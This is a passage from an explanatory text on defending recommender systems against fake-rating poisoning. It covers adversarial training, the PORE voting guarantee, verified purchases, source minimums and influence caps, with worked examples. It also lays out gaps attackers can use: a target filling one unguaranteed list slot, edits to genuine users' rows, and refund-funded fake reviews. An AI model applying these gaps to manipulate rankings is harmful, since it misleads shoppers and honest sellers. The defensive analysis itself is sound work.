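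Suppose a book that Ana loves scores 0.80 for her and the target item scores 0.75. The order is correct, so ordinary training does little to widen the gap. But if small changes to the factors could lower the book's score by 0.1 and raise the target's by 0.1, the target would rank higher. Adversarial training is therefore designed to widen the gap to more than 0.2.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents a version called PamaCF. An earlier method, APR, used the same limit on Δ for every user. PamaCF allows larger changes for users with larger factors, because their recommendations can tolerate more disturbance during training.

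The table gives the results for matrix factorisation. Accuracy, measured without an attack, is the share of each user's held-back items that appeared in the model's top 20. The last three columns show the share of genuine users whose top 50 included a target item under the attack that worked best against the undefended model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, PamaCF | Target hits, ordinary training | Target hits, APR | Target hits, PamaCF |
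|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places visited) | 11.35% | 13.48% | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.079% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.76% | 4.18% | 0.223% | 0.185% | 0.135% |
| MIND (news) | 1.20% | 1.30% | 0.169% | 0.068% | 0.016% |

PamaCF made the model more accurate on all three datasets, which is surprising because adversarial training usually makes image-recognition models less accurate on ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training can reduce errors in a simplified recommender with a single item, though a real system may not meet the proof's assumptions. However, searching for the worst change at each training step takes extra computing time, and putting too much weight on the worst case gradually lowers accuracy.

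The evidence on protection is weaker. Even without a defence, the attacks reached no more than 0.25% of users, so the experiments don't show how PamaCF would handle a strong attack. APR, the older method, could make an attack more effective. On the news data, crude random profiles put the targets on 0.032% of lists with ordinary training and 0.083% with APR, a difference well beyond the variation between runs.

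Books with few ratings are a particular concern. Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes in its factors, but in the earlier factorisation example, eight false ratings moved an item's factor from −0.80 to +0.92. An operator should therefore test this defence on obscure and new items before relying on it.

### PORE's guarantee

None of these defences can promise to work against an attack that nobody has tried. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, offer a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever ratings the fake users submit. Their method works with any recommendation model:

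1. Choose a small group of users at random and train a model on their ratings alone.
2. Let that model vote for one or more items for each user in the group.
3. Repeat this many times with new random groups.
4. Recommend to each user the N items with the most votes.

If there are few fake users, many of the groups will contain none, and fake users can't affect the votes of those groups.

A small invented example shows how the guarantee follows. A shop has ten customers, including Ana, and each group has two people. Ana belongs to nine possible groups, one with each of the other customers. Each of those nine groups casts one vote for a book to recommend to her. Book A gets five votes, Book B two, and Books C and D one each, so the shop recommends A and B to her.

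Each fake user adds one more group that contains Ana, and in the worst case the attacker controls its vote. The original nine votes don't change. To push Book A off the list, the attacker would have to bring two other books up to its five votes. That takes at least seven fake users, three to add votes for Book B and four for Book C. With six or fewer, Book A is certain to stay.

In general, PORE guarantees that at least r of a user's N recommendations remain under any attack with up to a given number of fake users. In the example, N is 2 and r is 1. A real dataset has far too many possible groups to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues train up to 100,000 models and use statistics to estimate the rest. They set the margins of error so that the chance of a wrong guarantee for even one user is at most 0.1%.

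### What the guarantee leaves open

A push attack may need only one place on each list. If the target in the example is Book C, two fake users can raise its votes from one to three. It then overtakes Book B, and Ana sees A and C. The attack has succeeded even though the guarantee held, since Book A is still recommended.

The same is true of longer lists. Suppose every customer gets ten recommendations and PORE guarantees nine of them. The target could take the tenth place on every list, for a hit ratio of 100%. Only a guarantee that covers the whole list would keep out a target that wasn't already on it. Jia and colleagues designed PORE against attacks that make recommendations worse in general, and they left for future work the problem of limiting how many people see a target item.

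Their standard settings couldn't protect every film in a list of ten. On the small MovieLens dataset, each group contains 200 of the 943 users and votes for one film to recommend to each member. Adding one fake user creates new groups that could cast 27% as many votes on Ana's recommendations as the original groups. The film in tenth place can have at most 10% of the original votes, so in the worst case one fake user could get it replaced. With groups of 20, the same fake user would add only about 2%, but a model trained on 20 people's ratings is likely to be much less useful.

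An operator could use the same reasoning to protect against the promotion of a particular target book. If the last book on a customer's list has more votes than the target would have after receiving every new vote, the target can't enter that list. The operator could count the customers for whom this holds to put an upper limit on the hit ratio.

The guarantee also doesn't cover edits to genuine users' rows, because it defines an attack as adding new rows, with any ratings, and leaving existing rows unchanged. A customer who sells a rating changes an existing row, and so does an attacker who writes to the rating store. In the example, one of the votes for Book B came from Ana's group with some other customer. If edits to that customer's ratings switch the vote to Book C, C has two votes and B has one, the same result that took two fake users. An edit to Ana's own row could change all nine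 votes.

The operator must also calculate the guarantee from clean ratings. If the stored ratings already include fabricated profiles, PORE protects the poisoned recommendations against further changes.

Without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary item-based model. Its precision, the share of its ten recommendations that matched films the user had rated, was 33.3% on the small MovieLens dataset, against 33.1% for the ordinary model. On a larger dataset, it was 26.3% against 27.0%. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. If each small model took one second to train, 100,000 would take about 28 hours on one machine, although many machines could share the work. For a dataset with ten million ratings, the researchers trained only 1,000 models.

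### Verified purchases

A simpler approach is to make each false rating more expensive or less effective. Many shops accept or favour ratings from people who bought the item from them. This stops an attacker from opening 100 free accounts and rating a book from each, but sellers have found a way around it. DIGIT describes reviewers who buy the product, leave a glowing review and then get their money back from the seller through PayPal, sometimes with a fee on top.

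The added cost depends on the product. Suppose an independent author sells a $15 book that costs $3 to print, and the marketplace keeps 15% of the price. The author receives $12.75 from the sale, refunds the buyer $15 and loses the $3 book, so each rating costs $5.25 before any fee. A hundred ratings cost $525 for this book, $225 for an e-book at the same price with no printing cost, and $37,500 for a $500 camera that costs $300 to make. Requiring a purchase is therefore a fairly strong defence for expensive goods and a weak one for books.

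The rule also excludes honest people who received the book as a gift, borrowed it from a library or bought it elsewhere. It affects new customers most, because they can't tell the shop about the books they already own, and the model has little other data about them. The shop can avoid this by using unverified ratings to choose recommendations only for the customers who gave them.

### Minimum numbers of independent sources

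A shop can wait to recommend an item widely until enough independent people have rated it highly. It might treat accounts that share a payment card, device or delivery address as one source, and do the same with all ratings from one partner. In the example with 40 upload keys, all 100 fabricated ratings came through one key, so a rule requiring high ratings from at least three shops would have kept the book off other shops' lists.

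The rule would count people recruited on social media as independent, since they have their own cards and addresses, but it would at least force a seller to pay more of them. It would also treat honest members of a household, or students in the same residence, as a single person.

Requiring a minimum number of ratings hurts new and specialist items most. In the Amazon Instant Video data that Fang and colleagues used, the average video had fewer than five ratings, so a minimum of ten would have excluded more than half the catalogue. An excluded item also has fewer chances to collect the ratings it needs, which favours publishers who can afford advertising.

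### Caps on influence

A cap keeps every item eligible for recommendation but limits how much one source can affect its predicted ratings. In matrix factorisation, the shop can apply a cap by giving each rating a weight between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, four genuine users gave a book a 2 and eight fabricated users gave it a 5, which raised the prediction from 2.20 to 3.92. Suppose all eight came from one source, and the shop caps each source's total weight on any book at 2. Each false rating then has a weight of 0.25, the item's factor becomes (−4 + 4) ÷ (1 + 4 + 2) = 0, and the prediction falls to 3.00.

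The cap has no effect if the eight ratings come from eight separate sources, as they would if the seller had paid eight real customers, so the prediction is 3.92 again. The shop could also give half weight to ratings from new accounts. This would reduce the prediction to 3.44 if all eight accounts were new, but a rating sold by an older account would keep its full weight.

The cap also reduces the influence of honest ratings. Suppose eight customers of one shop discover a new book and all give it a 5. The model predicts a rating of 4.78 for similar readers if those ratings have full weight, but 4.33 with the cap of 2, which could keep the book off some lists. The cap need not hurt new customers' own recommendations, as long as the shop applies it only when calculating an item's factor and counts their ratings in full when calculating their own factors.

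| Limit | False ratings that get past it | Cost to honest new users | Cost to new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | Purchases that the seller refunds | Ratings of gifts and earlier purchases don't count for others | Early readers with free copies don't count |
| Minimum number of sources | Ratings from enough separate paid customers | People who share a card or address count as one | No wide recommendation until enough people have rated them |
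| Cap on each source | Ratings spread over many sources | Less influence on what others see | Slower rise if early fans share a source |

All three limits make it harder for a new book to find its first readers. The shop can partly offset this by reserving a recommendation slot for randomly chosen books, as described earlier. Ratings from customers who first saw a book in that slot are also harder to buy, because the seller can't choose who sees it there. The shop could exempt those ratings from the cap and count them first towards the minimum.
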